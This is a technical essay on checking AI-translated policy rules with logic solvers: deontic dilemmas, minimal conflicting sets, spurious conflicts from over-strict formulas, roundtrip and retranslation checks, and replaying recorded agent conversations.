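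Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory excludes such dilemmas. Philosophers who accept dilemmas must reject a principle from each argument. Bernard Williams, for example, denied that having two duties always implies a duty to do both, and others deny that "ought" implies "can". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the first argument is harder to escape. Even E. J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a deontic logic without D would contain only truisms and paradoxes.

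Examples are the best evidence that real moral dilemmas exist. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and will kill both if she refuses. The same principle protects each child, so it can't override itself. Those who deny that such dilemmas exist reply that her duty is to save one *or* the other. They also point out that people often don't know which duty prevails, but that this doesn't prove neither does.

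Defenders add that Sophie would rightly feel guilty whichever child she saved, and that guilt is appropriate only after wrongdoing. But she could feel terrible regret without having done wrong, as an army medic might after amputating a leg with too little anaesthetic. Anyone who insists that the right feeling is guilt is already assuming that she faced a dilemma, so this argument doesn't settle whether she did.

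A company doesn't have to settle whether someone's final duties can conflict, because both sides of that debate accept that rules can. *Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) builds this distinction into its method. Norms may conflict, but the obligations derived from them must be consistent, so conflicts have to be resolved as the obligations are derived. This suits an agent, which can keep both written rules on record without ever receiving two incompatible instructions.

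Other logicians allow the obligations themselves to conflict. Deleting D alone is not enough, because K and the rule that logical truths are obligatory still cause deontic explosion. For any r, "send → (¬send → r)" is a logical truth and therefore obligatory. Applying K twice, with O send and O¬send, then gives Or. The company would be obliged both to delete its whole database and not to delete it.

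*Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (2024) lists the logician Lou Goble's three requirements for a conflict-tolerant logic. Such a logic must treat conflicting duties as consistent, must not derive from them that everything is obligatory, and must still support the familiar inferences about duties. Meeting all three is difficult. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) examines logics that tolerate some contradictions and finds that one of them handles only "weak" dilemmas. When a ban uses a strong, classical form of "not", as in Sophie's case, the conflict still causes explosion.

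The table shows what each approach yields for the customer who asks during a long hold.

| Logic | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard deontic logic | Contradiction |
| Defeasible, with R3 above R2 | The company must not send the copy |
| Defeasible, with no priority | Neither a duty nor a ban |
| Conflict-tolerant | Both a duty and a ban, recorded as a dilemma |

A developer who sees the contradiction in the first row may start looking for a translation error that isn't there. With a conflict-tolerant logic, the developer may instead miss a real translation error. If a model drops the exception from R1, the logic records the resulting false conflict as a dilemma, just as it would a genuine conflict.

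## What a solver's conflict report shows and what it cannot

When a solver returns "unsatisfiable", the developer needs to know which rules are responsible. From a policy of fifty rules, a solver can pick out the few that clash, which narrows the search for a translation error. But the solver works only with formulas, so it can't check whether any of them matches its written rule.

### Finding the rules that clash

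*Reasoning About Inconsistent Formulas* (Marques-Silva and Mencía, 2020) divides the formulas into a fixed part that must hold and a part that can be dropped. For a planner, the fixed part B consists of the starting facts, the available actions with their effects, and the goal, while the norms can be dropped. A minimal conflicting set, also called a minimal unsatisfiable core, is a set of norms that cannot all be satisfied together with B, but can be if any one of them is removed.

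The simplest way to find such a set is deletion, which starts with all the norms and takes each one out in turn. A norm stays out for good if the rest still conflict, and goes back in if they don't. The norms that remain after one pass form a minimal conflicting set.

This example uses the original rules about customer records, except that R1 is mistranslated as R1*, ∀t ¬leave(t), which omits the exception for customers who ask. It also adds a harmless rule, R6, that the agent must log each request on the day it arrives, ∀t (ask(t) → log(t)). The customer asks on day 0, and there is no legal hold. The only goal is to reply to the customer, and a refusal counts as a reply.

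| Rule taken out | Rules still in | Verdict | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1* | R2, R3, R6 | Satisfiable (send the copy on day 3) | Put R1* back |
| R2 | R1*, R3, R6 | Satisfiable (refuse) | Put R2 back |
| R3 | R1*, R2, R6 | Unsatisfiable | Leave R3 out |
| R6 | R1*, R2 | Unsatisfiable | Leave R6 out |

The result is {R1*, R2}. If the goal were instead to send the customer a copy, R1* would conflict with the goal on its own, deletion would discard R2, and the result would be {R1*}.

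A minimal conflicting set that contains only one rule doesn't prove that the rule is wrong. In one of Sarkar's tests, a program had to colour four points, each connected to all the others, using three colours so that no connected points matched. The minimal conflicting set contained only the rule against matching colours. That rule was correct, but the task was impossible because four points that are all connected need four colours.

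Minimal sets can also be fairly large. For the duty roster that the model had made impossible, deletion returned seven constraints: the mistranslated staffing requirement and the correct limits on six workers' hours. Sarkar's system passes the whole set to the model for repair.

Deletion needs one solver call per rule. Marques-Silva and Mencía list faster methods, such as QuickXplain, which tests groups of rules together. The number of calls QuickXplain needs grows roughly with k·log(m/k), where m is the number of rules and k is the size of the largest minimal set. For a clash between two rules out of a thousand, that means dozens of calls instead of a thousand.

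### Several ways to remove a conflict

A correction set is a set of rules whose removal makes the remaining rules satisfiable. It is minimal if no smaller part of it would be enough. The example has two minimal correction sets, {R1*} and {R2}. The agent can send the copy on day 3 if R1* is removed, or refuse if R2 is removed. The formulas give no reason to prefer either removal, even though the company wrote the duty in R2 and never wrote the ban in R1*.

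*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) uses correction sets in a setting where this symmetry is harmless. A parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, but dinner and the match both fall in the evening. Dropping either one solves the problem, so the system explains the conflict and lets the parent choose. This works because the choice depends on what the parent prefers. Asking a user which rule they would rather give up won't settle whether R1* matches the policy, because that is a question of fact.

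Developers can also give each rule a weight and have the solver find the correction set with the lowest total weight. If the weights reflect how important the rules are, the solver could easily drop the wrong rule. The company probably cares more about keeping records inside than about a thirty-day deadline, so the solver would drop R2 and keep the mistranslated ban. To find translation errors, developers would have to weight each rule by how confident someone is in its formula.

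A policy can contain several conflicts. Suppose a legal hold covers the record from day 0 to day 30. Then {R1*, R2} is a minimal conflicting set, and so is {R2, R3}, which is a conflict in the written rules. Deletion finds only one, and the order in which it tries to remove the rules determines which. If it removes R1* first, R2 and R3 still conflict, so R1* stays out and the result is {R2, R3}. If it removes R3 first, the result is {R1*, R2}. A developer who gets that result and repairs R1* will then see a second conflict and may think the repair failed.

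The minimal correction sets are now {R2} and {R1*, R3}. A solver that removes as few rules as possible would therefore remove R2, even though R2's translation is correct.

*Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (2026) proves in general that removing rules resolves every conflict exactly when the removed rules include at least one from each minimal conflicting set. If the removal misses one of these sets, the rules in that set still conflict. Conversely, if the remaining rules conflict, they contain a minimal conflicting set that the removal missed.

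The number of options can grow very quickly. Ten unrelated pairs of clashing rules give ten minimal conflicting sets but 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal correction sets, because removing either rule in a pair resolves that pair's conflict. Listing every option for a person to choose from is therefore not always practical.

### Every spurious conflict contains an over-strict rule

The solver can't identify the wrong formula, but a short proof shows what kind of error to look for. For each norm i in a conflicting set, let Wᵢ be a formula that expresses the written rule under one fixed reading, and let fᵢ be the model's formula. Assume B is right and both formulas use the same vocabulary.

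**Result.** If every Wᵢ implies fᵢ, and B and the fᵢ are unsatisfiable together, then B and the Wᵢ are also unsatisfiable together.

**Proof.** Each Wᵢ implies fᵢ, so any plan that satisfied B and every Wᵢ would also satisfy B and every fᵢ. No plan satisfies B and every fᵢ, so no plan satisfies B and every Wᵢ.

In a spurious conflict, some plan satisfies all the written rules but not all the formulas, so at least one formula must be stricter than its written rule. If no formula is too strict, a formal conflict is therefore a real one. In the example, the plan to send the copy on day 3 satisfies the written R1 and R2 but violates R1*.

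The result applies to each minimal conflicting set separately. During the long legal hold, {R1*, R2} must still contain an over-strict rule, even though the policy has a real conflict elsewhere.

AWS describes an over-strict translation that causes this kind of trouble in its own service. A parental leave rule should have the form "if an employee meets these conditions, they are eligible". If the formal version is just `(= eligibleForParentalLeave true)`, the service treats everyone as eligible, so any question about an employee who isn't eligible contradicts the policy.

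A conflict can contain an over-strict formula and still be real, so the reverse of the result is false. Andresel and colleagues tested three requirements about granting requests. The model mistranslated one of them, but the English requirements did contradict each other. Finding an over-strict formula is therefore a reason to repair it and run the solver again, but it doesn't show that the conflict was spurious.

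If someone has a trusted formula for a rule, a solver can check directly whether a model's translation is too strict. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's formula A with a reference A* by testing whether A ∧ ¬A* and A* ∧ ¬A are both unsatisfiable, in which case the formulas are equivalent. Only the second test matters for a false conflict, because A* ∧ ¬A is satisfiable when the reference allows a case that the model's formula excludes. But a company with trusted formulas for all its rules wouldn't need the model's translations.

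A solver's verdict alone can't replace a reference formula. Singh and colleagues consider pairs of formulas that give the same verdict, where only one is equivalent to the reference. A score based only on the verdict is the same for both, so it can't tell them apart better than chance. In their main benchmark of 950 translations of 197 problems, 260 translations gave the expected verdict without being equivalent to the reference. Some of these may be acceptable, because a formula can differ from an incomplete reference for good reasons.

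Singh and colleagues trained a model to read the problem text alongside the formula, and it did much better. Given an equivalent and a non-equivalent translation, it scored the equivalent one higher about 96% of the time.

### Where the result fails

The proof assumes that the facts are right. *Automated Consistency Analysis for Legal Contracts* (Khoja, Kölbl and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the conflict depends on a single fact. The paper's tool, ContractCheck, uses Z3 to look for clauses in company sale agreements that contradict each other or that nobody can carry out. In an invented contract, Eva sells a pretzel bakery to Chris for €40,000, but a bank owns the bakery as security for Eva's debts. Only the owner can transfer it, so Eva can't do what the contract requires.

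If Eva had repaid the debt and nobody had updated the record of ownership, the solver would find the same conflict, even with every clause translated perfectly. Another conflict in the contract doesn't depend on who owns the bakery. Warranty claims expire 42 days after the sale closes, but the periods for complaining, fixing the problem and paying compensation add up to 56 days.

The list of actions can be wrong too. Suppose the company requires encryption for every copy it sends, and the agent has an encryption tool that the planner's action list omits. The solver won't find a plan for sending a copy, even though the agent could send one. A search that stops too early has a similar effect. If a legal hold ends on day 20 and the planner searches only 14 days ahead, it won't find the plan to send the copy on day 21. A solver that runs out of time may return "unknown", which isn't evidence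 of a conflict. A better translation of the rules wouldn't help in any of these cases.

The proof and the deletion method both rely on ordinary logic being monotonic, which means that adding a formula never removes a contradiction. Answer set programming isn't monotonic. The line `:- not consent.` excludes every world in which nothing establishes consent. On its own, it leaves no world at all, but adding the line `consent.` makes the program consistent. *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht, 2017) uses a similar two-rule program to show that a consistent set of rules can have an inconsistent subset.

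Deletion can then blame the wrong rule. Suppose a program contains these two lines along with the clashing R1* and R2, and deletion starts with `consent.`:

1. Without `consent.`, the program is still inconsistent, so the line stays out.
2. Without R1*, the program is still inconsistent, but now only because nothing establishes consent. R1* stays out.
3. R2 stays out for the same reason.
4. Without `:- not consent.`, nothing is left to conflict, so that line goes back in.

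The result is the consent requirement alone, which had nothing to do with the original conflict. The over-strictness result also fails here. Leaving out a rule can't cause a conflict in ordinary logic, but omitting `consent.` from the translation causes one in this program.

Brewka and colleagues solve the problem with a stronger definition, which counts a subset as strongly inconsistent only if it stays inconsistent no matter which of the program's other rules are added. The consent requirement is not strongly inconsistent, because adding `consent.` makes it consistent, but {R1*, R2} is.

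Sarkar also uses answer set programming but avoids the problem more simply, by keeping the facts and the rule that generates possible solutions in the fixed part and deleting only constraints. Removing a constraint can only add solutions, so the method works as it does in ordinary logic. In the example, `consent.` would stay in the fixed part.

### Real conflicts that the solver misses

Translations that are too lenient can hide real conflicts, so a verdict of "satisfiable" is reliable only if every formula implies its written rule, which is the reverse of the earlier condition.

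Over-lenient errors can also hide over-strict ones. If the model turns R2's "must send" into "may send", the agent can obey R1* by refusing every request, and the solver reports no conflict. When someone later corrects R2, the solver reports the clash with R1* for the first time, and a developer might mistake the correction for the cause and undo it.

Systems that ask for a revision only when the solver finds no solution therefore catch only the translation errors that make the program unsolvable. Sarkar notes that in such a loop, a missing constraint that leaves the program solvable never triggers a repair.

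### When a claim and its negation are both impossible

Some systems use a solver to check claims, such as a chatbot's answers, rather than to search for plans. A conflict in the rules can then look like a proof. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) train models to check their reasoning with Z3. They define the possible results as follows, where C is the context (the facts and rules) and c is the claim.

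| C alone | C ∧ c | C ∧ ¬c | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | It follows from the context |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | It contradicts the context |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Satisfiable | It is possible but not certain |
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | None, because the context is inconsistent |

Solvers prove a claim by showing that its negation contradicts the context. This works only if the context is consistent, because an inconsistent context contradicts every claim. Suppose the context contains R1*, R2 and a request on day 0, and the claim is that the company will send a copy by day 30. A system that tested only the negation would report the claim as proved, and one that tested only the claim would report it as refuted. Testing both shows that the context itself is inconsistent.

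This test doesn't locate the fault, because every other claim gives the same result. For example, the claim that the agent logs the request and its negation are both impossible, even though R6 plays no part in the conflict.

Amazon's service returns IMPOSSIBLE in such cases. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* lists two causes. The policy may contradict itself, for example with the rules "All employees get vacation days" and "No employees get vacation days", or the question may contain an impossible premise, such as an employee who works negative hours. A developer could tell these apart by running deletion with the premises among the removable formulas. In the negative-hours example, the minimal conflicting set would contain both the premise and the rule it breaks.

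The result is the same whether the policy contradicts itself in English or only in translation. The service also reports a confidence score for its translation, but the score applies to the question and answer being tested, so a high score doesn't mean the policy's formulas match the original document.

### How many conflict reports are spurious

The share of conflict reports that are spurious depends on how often each kind of conflict occurs, and there are no good measurements of this for norms. The closest evidence is in *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025). Six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote programs to solve 100 scheduling problems, 100 travel problems and 100 logic puzzles. Each program was either ordinary Python or code for Z3.

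The paper distinguishes four outcomes: an error, "no plan", a wrong plan and a correct plan. After an error or a "no plan" message, the model could revise its program up to five times. Amonkar and colleagues found that revision removed most "no plan" results for DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on trip and meeting planning. Wrong plans were more persistent, partly because they didn't trigger a revision.

These "no plan" results were probably almost all false. Earlier work on the same planning problems scored answers against known solutions, and the calendar-scheduling prompt states that a solution exists. The paper charts how often "no plan" occurred but doesn't discuss the rate.

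It does analyse the causes of 80 failures by Qwen3 and GPT-5, counting "no plan" and wrong plans together. Most failures, including 95% of Qwen3's, came from constraints that the model had defined wrongly. Missing constraints were much less common. Some mistakes were tiny, such as a meeting time of 9:16 that should have been 9:18.

Revision may not work as well for norms. When every problem has a solution, "no plan" always means the program has an error. But a company's rules can really conflict, and when they do, a model that keeps revising until a plan appears will eventually weaken a correct rule.

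The share of reported conflicts that are spurious depends on how often translation errors create them. Suppose, for illustration, that genuine conflicts occur in 1% of tasks and that over-lenient formulas hide 10% of them. The solver then reports a genuine conflict in 0.9% of tasks. If it reports spurious conflicts in another s% of tasks, the spurious share of all reports is s/(s + 0.9). The table shows the result for 10,000 tasks at two invented values of s.

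| Tasks with a spurious conflict | Spurious reports | Genuine reports | Spurious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 90 | 85% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 90 | 18% |

At the higher rate, a developer who sees a conflict should suspect the translation first. At the lower rate, the conflict is probably genuine, but nearly one report in five is still false. False and genuine reports are equally common when s is 0.9%, so a translation process that causes spurious conflicts in one task in a hundred would produce more false reports than genuine ones.

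The agent uses the same formulas for every task, so the developer wouldn't need to investigate each of the 500 spurious reports separately. R1* alone would cause a conflict each time a customer asked for a copy, and deletion could return the same pair of rules each time. If the developer groups the reports by minimal conflicting set, one correction to R1 could clear hundreds of them.

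## Checking the conflicting rules against the written text

Once a solver has narrowed a conflict down to a few rules, someone has to compare their formulas with the policy. In the customer-records example, the minimal conflicting set is {R1*, R2}, where R1* is the ban on records leaving the company without its exception for customers who ask. If the conflict is spurious, at least one of the two formulas must be stricter than its written rule. But nobody knows yet whether it is spurious, so the checker should treat both rules alike and take each through the same steps:

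1. Find the words in the policy that the formula came from.
2. Give the formula to a reader who hasn't seen those words, have the reader turn it back into English, and compare the result with the policy.
3. Translate the original words into logic again, without looking at the first formula.
4. Use a solver to test whether the two formulas are equivalent or one is stricter.
5. If the first formula was wrong, put the corrected one in its place and run the conflict check again.

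A person can do the second and third steps, and so can a language model in a fresh session.

### Finding the source words

Tracing a rule back to the written text is easy if the translator recorded where it came from. *FCP* (Shashank, 2026) describes the Formal Context Protocol, a system that checks AI-written code, hardware designs and agents against the original request. Each requirement includes a word-for-word quotation from the request. Ordinary code looks up the quotation in the request every time it loads the requirement, which catches any quotation a model invented.

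A rule that the policy never states, such as the one requiring the manager's approval for every copy, fails at this step because no sentence supports it. R1* passes because its quotation, "Customer records must not leave the company", does appear in the policy, but the exception comes later in the same sentence. The checker therefore needs the whole sentence, the definitions it relies on and any clause that refers to it, such as one beginning "Notwithstanding R1".

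Palumbo and colleagues check translated policies in both directions before using them. They check whether every written requirement has at least one formal rule, and whether the text justifies every formal rule. The second check is more directly relevant to false conflicts, but the first also matters, because the translation can omit an exception stated in its own sentence and leave no formula to inspect.

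### Translating the formula back into English

A reader who gets only ∀t ¬leave(t) and a definition of leave(t) will write something like "Customer records never leave the company". Comparing this with the original sentence makes the missing "unless" obvious. The source should stay hidden until the back-translation is finished, because a reader who already knows the policy could easily supply the exception from memory.

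*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) automates the comparison with the same roundtrip that Hall and Eiers used on the dialysis requirements. The method translates a rule into logic, back into English and into logic again, then compares the two formulas. Nobody has to read the translations, but the method would miss the error in R1*. The back-translation, "Customer records never leave the company", translates into exactly ∀t ¬leave(t), so the formulas match and the wrong rule passes unless someone compares the back-translation with the policy.

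The experiment used traffic and wildlife rules from Texas law. When the formulas didn't match, the model diagnosed which of the three translations had failed and redid that one and any later ones, for up to three rounds.

| Rules | Model | Matched at first | Matched after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 85% |
| 150 traffic | GPT-5.2 | 61% | 83% |
| 77 wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% | 86% |
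| 76 wildlife | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 79% |

The improvement is weaker evidence of better rules than it seems, because most of Claude's repairs made the formulas match without changing the rule in use. A planner uses only the first formula, and Claude traced only 25% of the traffic failures and 32% of the wildlife failures to the first translation.

One of the paper's authors also judged 25 of Claude's formulas without seeing the solver's verdicts. Of the 14 that had passed the roundtrip, 13 captured the rule and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that had failed, eight captured the rule and three had minor errors. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a failed roundtrip usually results from an error in the checking rather than in the formula.

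Exceptions caused some of the failures that no repair method could fix. In these cases, the back-translation restated the exception as a positive rule, and the last translation then reversed its meaning. Lost exceptions are an obvious source of false conflicts, so a person should read the back-translation of any rule that contains an exception.

Results elsewhere range from excellent to barely better than chance. Hall and Eiers ran a roundtrip on 144 requirements for a pump that delivers painkillers. The formulas matched for 135 requirements at the first attempt and for the other nine after one repair. Singh and colleagues tried back-translation on 488 formulas, of which 184 gave the expected verdict without being equivalent to the reference. Given one equivalent and one non-equivalent formula, the method scored the equivalent one higher only 58% of the time, against 50% for guessing. This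 was a rival team's version of the method, so the result may understate how well the method can work.

### Translating the rule again and testing which version is stricter

A fresh translation starts from the policy's text, so it may recover the exception missing from R1*. Let f be the formula in use, g the fresh translation, and D the background facts that hold for every task. A solver can compare f and g the same way it compares a formula with a trusted reference.

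| D ∧ f ∧ ¬g | D ∧ g ∧ ¬f | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsatisfiable | Unsatisfiable | Equivalent |
| Unsatisfiable | Satisfiable | f is stricter |
| Satisfiable | Unsatisfiable | f is more lenient |
| Satisfiable | Satisfiable | Each excludes something the other allows |

Let f be R1* and g the correct R1. The first combination is unsatisfiable, because if no record ever leaves, none leaves without a request. The second is satisfiable, and the solver gives an example in which a customer asks on day 0 and the record leaves on day 3. So R1* is stricter than R1. The checker can also ask the policy's owner whether the company allows what happens in the example, and the owner can answer without knowing logic.

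This test works only if both formulas use the same variables. Hall and Eiers gave every translator the same list of 85, but a fault in a shared list affects every translation. If the list has one variable, `message`, for both legal notices and marketing, a second translator will merge the two just as the first did. Someone should check the variable definitions separately.

Comparing formulas also catches errors that don't change the solver's verdict. Hall and Eiers introduced one error at a time into their 64 dialysis requirements, in one case reversing what the machine must do when the fluid gets too cold. Every altered set was still consistent, but comparing each altered formula with the original revealed 63 of the 64 errors.

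The checker should compare one rule at a time. Singh and colleagues point out that any two unsatisfiable formulas count as equivalent. If all the conflicting rules and the facts of the task were joined into one formula per translation, an equivalence test would report a match whenever both translations contained a conflict, however different they were.

In Shashank's hardware study, two isolated sessions of Claude Sonnet translated the requirements for each of four chip designs. Only 44 of the 98 translations matched the reference reading. All 45 disagreements between the sessions involved a real error. When the sessions agreed, they were right nine times and wrong twice. Disagreement was a more reliable warning here than in the Texas roundtrips, probably because both formulas came straight from the text, with no intermediate English version to distort the second. A disagreement shows that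 at least one formula is wrong, but the checker has to reread the text to find out which.

Some differences between translations are harmless because another rule already excludes the cases where they differ. Shashank therefore adds a second comparison, limited to behaviour that meets all the other requirements. This raised the number of requirements his system could accept without review from 7 to 31 out of 104, and it still certified none of the violated ones. But when rules conflict, this comparison can hide an error. Suppose a model also misreads R2's thirty days as ten. Once a customer asks, R1* rules out both versions of R2, so they look equivalent while R1* stays in the policy. Translations of rules in a conflicting set therefore need to be compared without assuming that the other rules hold.

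### A grammar as the second translator

If both translators are language models, they may misread a rule in the same way. Clark and Katz avoid this with a hand-built grammar of English. Their system, FOL-Proof, finds the readings of a sentence that the grammar permits, turns them into formulas, and uses the Z3 solver to check whether the model's formula is equivalent to any of them. If it can't complete the search, it abstains.

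They tested it on 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error.

| Method | Correct formulas accepted | Wrong formulas rejected |
|---|---|---|
| FOL-Proof | 100% | 100% |
| One language model as judge | 98.8% | 49.9% |
| Majority of three models | 99.9% | 26.8% |
| Roundtrip through English | 0.9% | 98.8% |

The comparison overstates FOL-Proof's advantage, because the other methods used small models from 2024. FOL-Proof would also abstain more often on a real policy than on ProofWriter, a benchmark of simple sentences, where it abstained on about 22% of correct formulas. Its logic has no arithmetic, so it couldn't check R2's thirty days.

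A formula can also match a reading that the grammar permits but nobody would intend. Five of FOL-Proof's errors on model-written translations involved sentences like "Some A is not P", where it accepted the formula for "No A is P". If a policy said that some records are not for release, FOL-Proof could accept a formula that bans releasing any record, and over-strict formulas like this cause false conflicts.

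Clark and Katz then asked a model to fix 500 rejected translations, with up to three attempts at each. When they only told the model to try again, FOL-Proof accepted 4.8%. Giving it a short diagnosis of the error raised this to 22.8%, and showing it the permitted formulas raised it to 62.6%. The 62.6% figure mostly measures agreement with the checker, because the model could succeed by copying one of the formulas it was shown.

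### Substituting the corrected rule

Replacing R1* with R1 removes the conflict between R1* and R2, so that conflict was spurious. If another conflict remains, such as the one between R2 and R3 during a long legal hold, its formulas also need to be compared with the text. If they match the text, and the facts and the action list are right, the written rules do conflict.

Removing a conflict doesn't show that the new formula is right, because any sufficiently lenient formula would remove it. For example, "Records may leave the company on Tuesdays" would let the agent send the copy. The checker should therefore use the written text to settle each translation before anyone runs the solver again.

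### Keeping the conflict from the checker

The people and models that retranslate a rule should not be told that it is part of a conflict. A translator told that R1 and R2 conflict may read an exception to R1 into an ambiguous phrase because it would resolve the conflict. R1 does have such an exception, but a translator told that R2 and R3 conflict during a legal hold could add one that the company never wrote.

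Nobody seems to have measured this effect for translated rules, but results from Amrollahi and colleagues suggest that a model may be more likely to find a fault where the prompt directs it to look. When two formulas in a roundtrip didn't match, they asked GPT-5.2 which translation had failed and told it to check the three in order, stopping at the first fault. On the first attempt, it identified the first translation as the failure for 84% of the traffic rules and 96% of the wildlife rules. When they asked it to consider all three translations together, the figures for the same rules fell to 9% and 16%.

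It is easy to hide the conflict from the checker. The checker receives one rule, its definitions and the clauses that refer to it, but not the verdict, the agent's task or the other conflicting rules. The same batch should include a few rules from outside the conflict, so that being asked about a rule doesn't reveal that it is part of one. If the conflicting rules refer to each other, the checker has to see both, since Amrollahi and colleagues warn that a rule translated alone can lose conditions stated elsewhere. The checker still doesn't need to know what the solver found.

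A checker who knows about the conflict would think hard about the situation where the rules conflict, and might spot an error that a blind checker would miss. This is a reason to tell the checker about the conflict after the blind translation is on record.

This separation is harder when the person who wrote the rules also wants the plan. In *U-Define* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users write their own rules for a language-model planner and mark each as hard or soft. The system translates the hard rules into a formal language, checks the plan against them, and shows the user which ones the plan violates. The user can then refine, relax or strengthen them. The user knows best what a rule was supposed to mean, but may loosen one that only needed a better translation. It would help to show the user a back-translation of each hard rule and ask whether it is right before showing which rules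 the plan broke.

### When translators agree on a disputed reading

Blind translators can agree on an answer to a question that the policy's author should decide. In one of Shashank's coding tasks, the request describes a gift card with a maximum balance of $500. A load of $100 or more earns a $5 bonus, and the program must refuse any load "that would take it over" the maximum. The request doesn't specify whether the bonus counts toward the maximum.

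Let b be the balance before the load, ℓ the load, and β the bonus, which is 5 if ℓ ≥ 100 and 0 otherwise. The balance after an accepted load, b + ℓ + β, must not exceed 500. The two readings differ over when the program must refuse:

Literal: refuse if and only if b + ℓ > 500
With the bonus: refuse if and only if b + ℓ + β > 500

| Load onto an empty card | Literal reading | Reading with the bonus |
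|---|---|---|
| $400 | Accept, new balance $405 | Accept, new balance $405 |
| $498 | Conflict: must accept, but the balance would be $503 | Refuse |
| $510 | Refuse | Refuse |

Two isolated sessions of Claude Opus translated the request, and both counted the bonus, as did the three Claude models that wrote the program. Under this reading a solver had no conflict to find, and the system certified three violations of the literal rule. These were the system's only false certificates in ten coding tasks.

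It is debatable whether the translators made a mistake, because Shashank used the literal reading as his reference and a shop might well prefer the other one. Whether the rules conflict depends on which reading is used.

A planner could also have this problem in reverse. Suppose its formula follows the literal reading and the solver reports a conflict over a $498 load. Two fresh translations both count the bonus, and they allow something the formula excludes. A checker who trusts the majority will change the formula to match, which removes the conflict but chooses a reading for the company without any evidence of what it meant. It would be better to ask the owner, "A customer loads $498 onto an empty card. What should happen?" This question doesn't reveal which answer would let the task go ahead.

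Adding more translators may not expose the ambiguity. In nine of the ten coding tasks, all three Claude models resolved a planted conflict the same way. Translators from several companies may differ more, as nine models did over the exception in the AI Act, but they can also share a misreading.

Warnings about ambiguous wording were more useful. In three tasks across the hardware and coding studies, independent translators agreed on a reading that differed from the reference, and each time the system had already flagged the phrase as ambiguous. In the gift-card task, however, the system flagged only the rule about the maximum balance, and not the rule about when to refuse a load, which depended on the same interpretation.

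Shashank's remedy is to have another isolated translator adopt the reading that nobody chose, then ask the author about any rule whose formula changes as a result. Across the ten tasks, this removed all three false certificates but also held back 12 of the 87 correct ones. A later version held back only three. Since he designed the remedy after seeing the failure and tested it on the same tasks, it may do less well on new ones. It also can't help with a misreading that nobody has flagged. Testing the rules on actions that the company is known to permit is more likely to reveal that kind of error.

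## Checking the rules against actions known to be permitted

Comparing formulas with the text can fail if every reader misunderstands the text in the same way. Actions known to be permitted provide a second kind of evidence. If a formal rule forbids an action that everyone agrees the policy allows, the translation is probably too strict. This test doesn't require a second translation, so it can expose a misreading that back-translation missed.

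In the customer-records example, the agent is clearly allowed to send a copy on day 3 to a customer who asked on day 0, provided there is no legal hold. When a program evaluates the formulas on these facts, R2 and R3 are true, but R1*, the ban without its exception, is false. Since sending the copy obeys the written rules and answers the request, the conflict between R1* and R2 must be spurious. The test also identifies R1* as the faulty formula, which the solver's conflict report could not do.

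If the written rules allow a complete plan p, any formula that is false for p is too strict. A formula that is true for p may still be too strict, because it may be false for another plan that the rules allow.

The plan has to be complete because some rules require actions. Suppose the model misreads R2's thirty days as ten, and a recorded agent sent the copy on day 20. The agent broke the formula by not sending the copy by day 10. A program that checks only the calls the agent made would accept the call on day 20 and miss the mistranslation.

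### Written cases and questions to the authors

Someone who knows the policy can write test cases before any agent exists. Each case below describes a complete course of events that R1, R2 and R3 allow, and would expose a different over-strict translation.

| Permitted course of events | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Customer asks on day 0, no hold, copy sent on day 3 | R1 has lost its exception |
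| Customer asks on day 0, no hold, copy sent on day 30 | R2's deadline is too early |
| Customer asks on day 0, hold ends on day 20, copy sent on day 21 | R3's ban outlasts the hold |
| Customer never asks, nothing sent | R2 requires a copy without a request |

If the right answer is unclear, someone can ask the people who wrote the rules. A good question describes one situation and one action: "A customer asked for a copy on Monday, and there is no legal hold. May the agent send it on Thursday?" A follow-up can change one fact, for example by adding a hold that ends on Wednesday. Asking which sentence of the policy supports the answer also helps, because the writers may describe what they want instead of what they wrote.

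### Replaying recorded conversations

Recorded conversations can supply many cases with little effort. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over conversations from an agent that ran without enforced rules. They keep the conversations that the benchmark scored as successful and count how many calls each rule would have refused.

This exposed a reversed rule in a telephone company's policy. The policy told the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model instead produced a rule that blocked payment requests while a bill was overdue:

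Written: request → overdue
Extracted: overdue → ¬request

An agent that obeyed both could never send a payment request. The extracted rule passed NOMOS's static checks because its condition and tool both existed. In the replay, however, it blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The model had also attached the same condition to the tool for resuming a phone line, where it blocked none of the 44 calls to that tool. Yu and colleagues therefore judge each pairing of a rule with a tool separately, so a developer can remove the faulty pairing and keep the other.

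Their system flags a pairing if it refuses at least 90% of the calls. That threshold catches a reversed rule, but it can easily miss a rule that has lost an exception, which causes wrong refusals only in the exceptional cases. It missed the rule that wrongly stopped basic economy passengers from changing cabin, because all the airline rules together refused only 31 of 43 calls (72%) to the tool for changing flights, so no pairing with that tool could reach the threshold. To find false conflicts, a developer should look at individual refusals, since one clear mistake shows that a rule is too strict.

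Refusals of permitted actions take some work to interpret. In successful conversations, the airline and retail rules refused 109 calls, and a language model acting as judge classified 57 of them as allowed by the policy. Of these, 48 depended on whether a customer's single "yes" covers several changes, which is a question for whoever wrote the policy. Another six concerned authentication, and the recorded facts supported the refusals. In the last three, the rules refused cabin changes that the policy allows.

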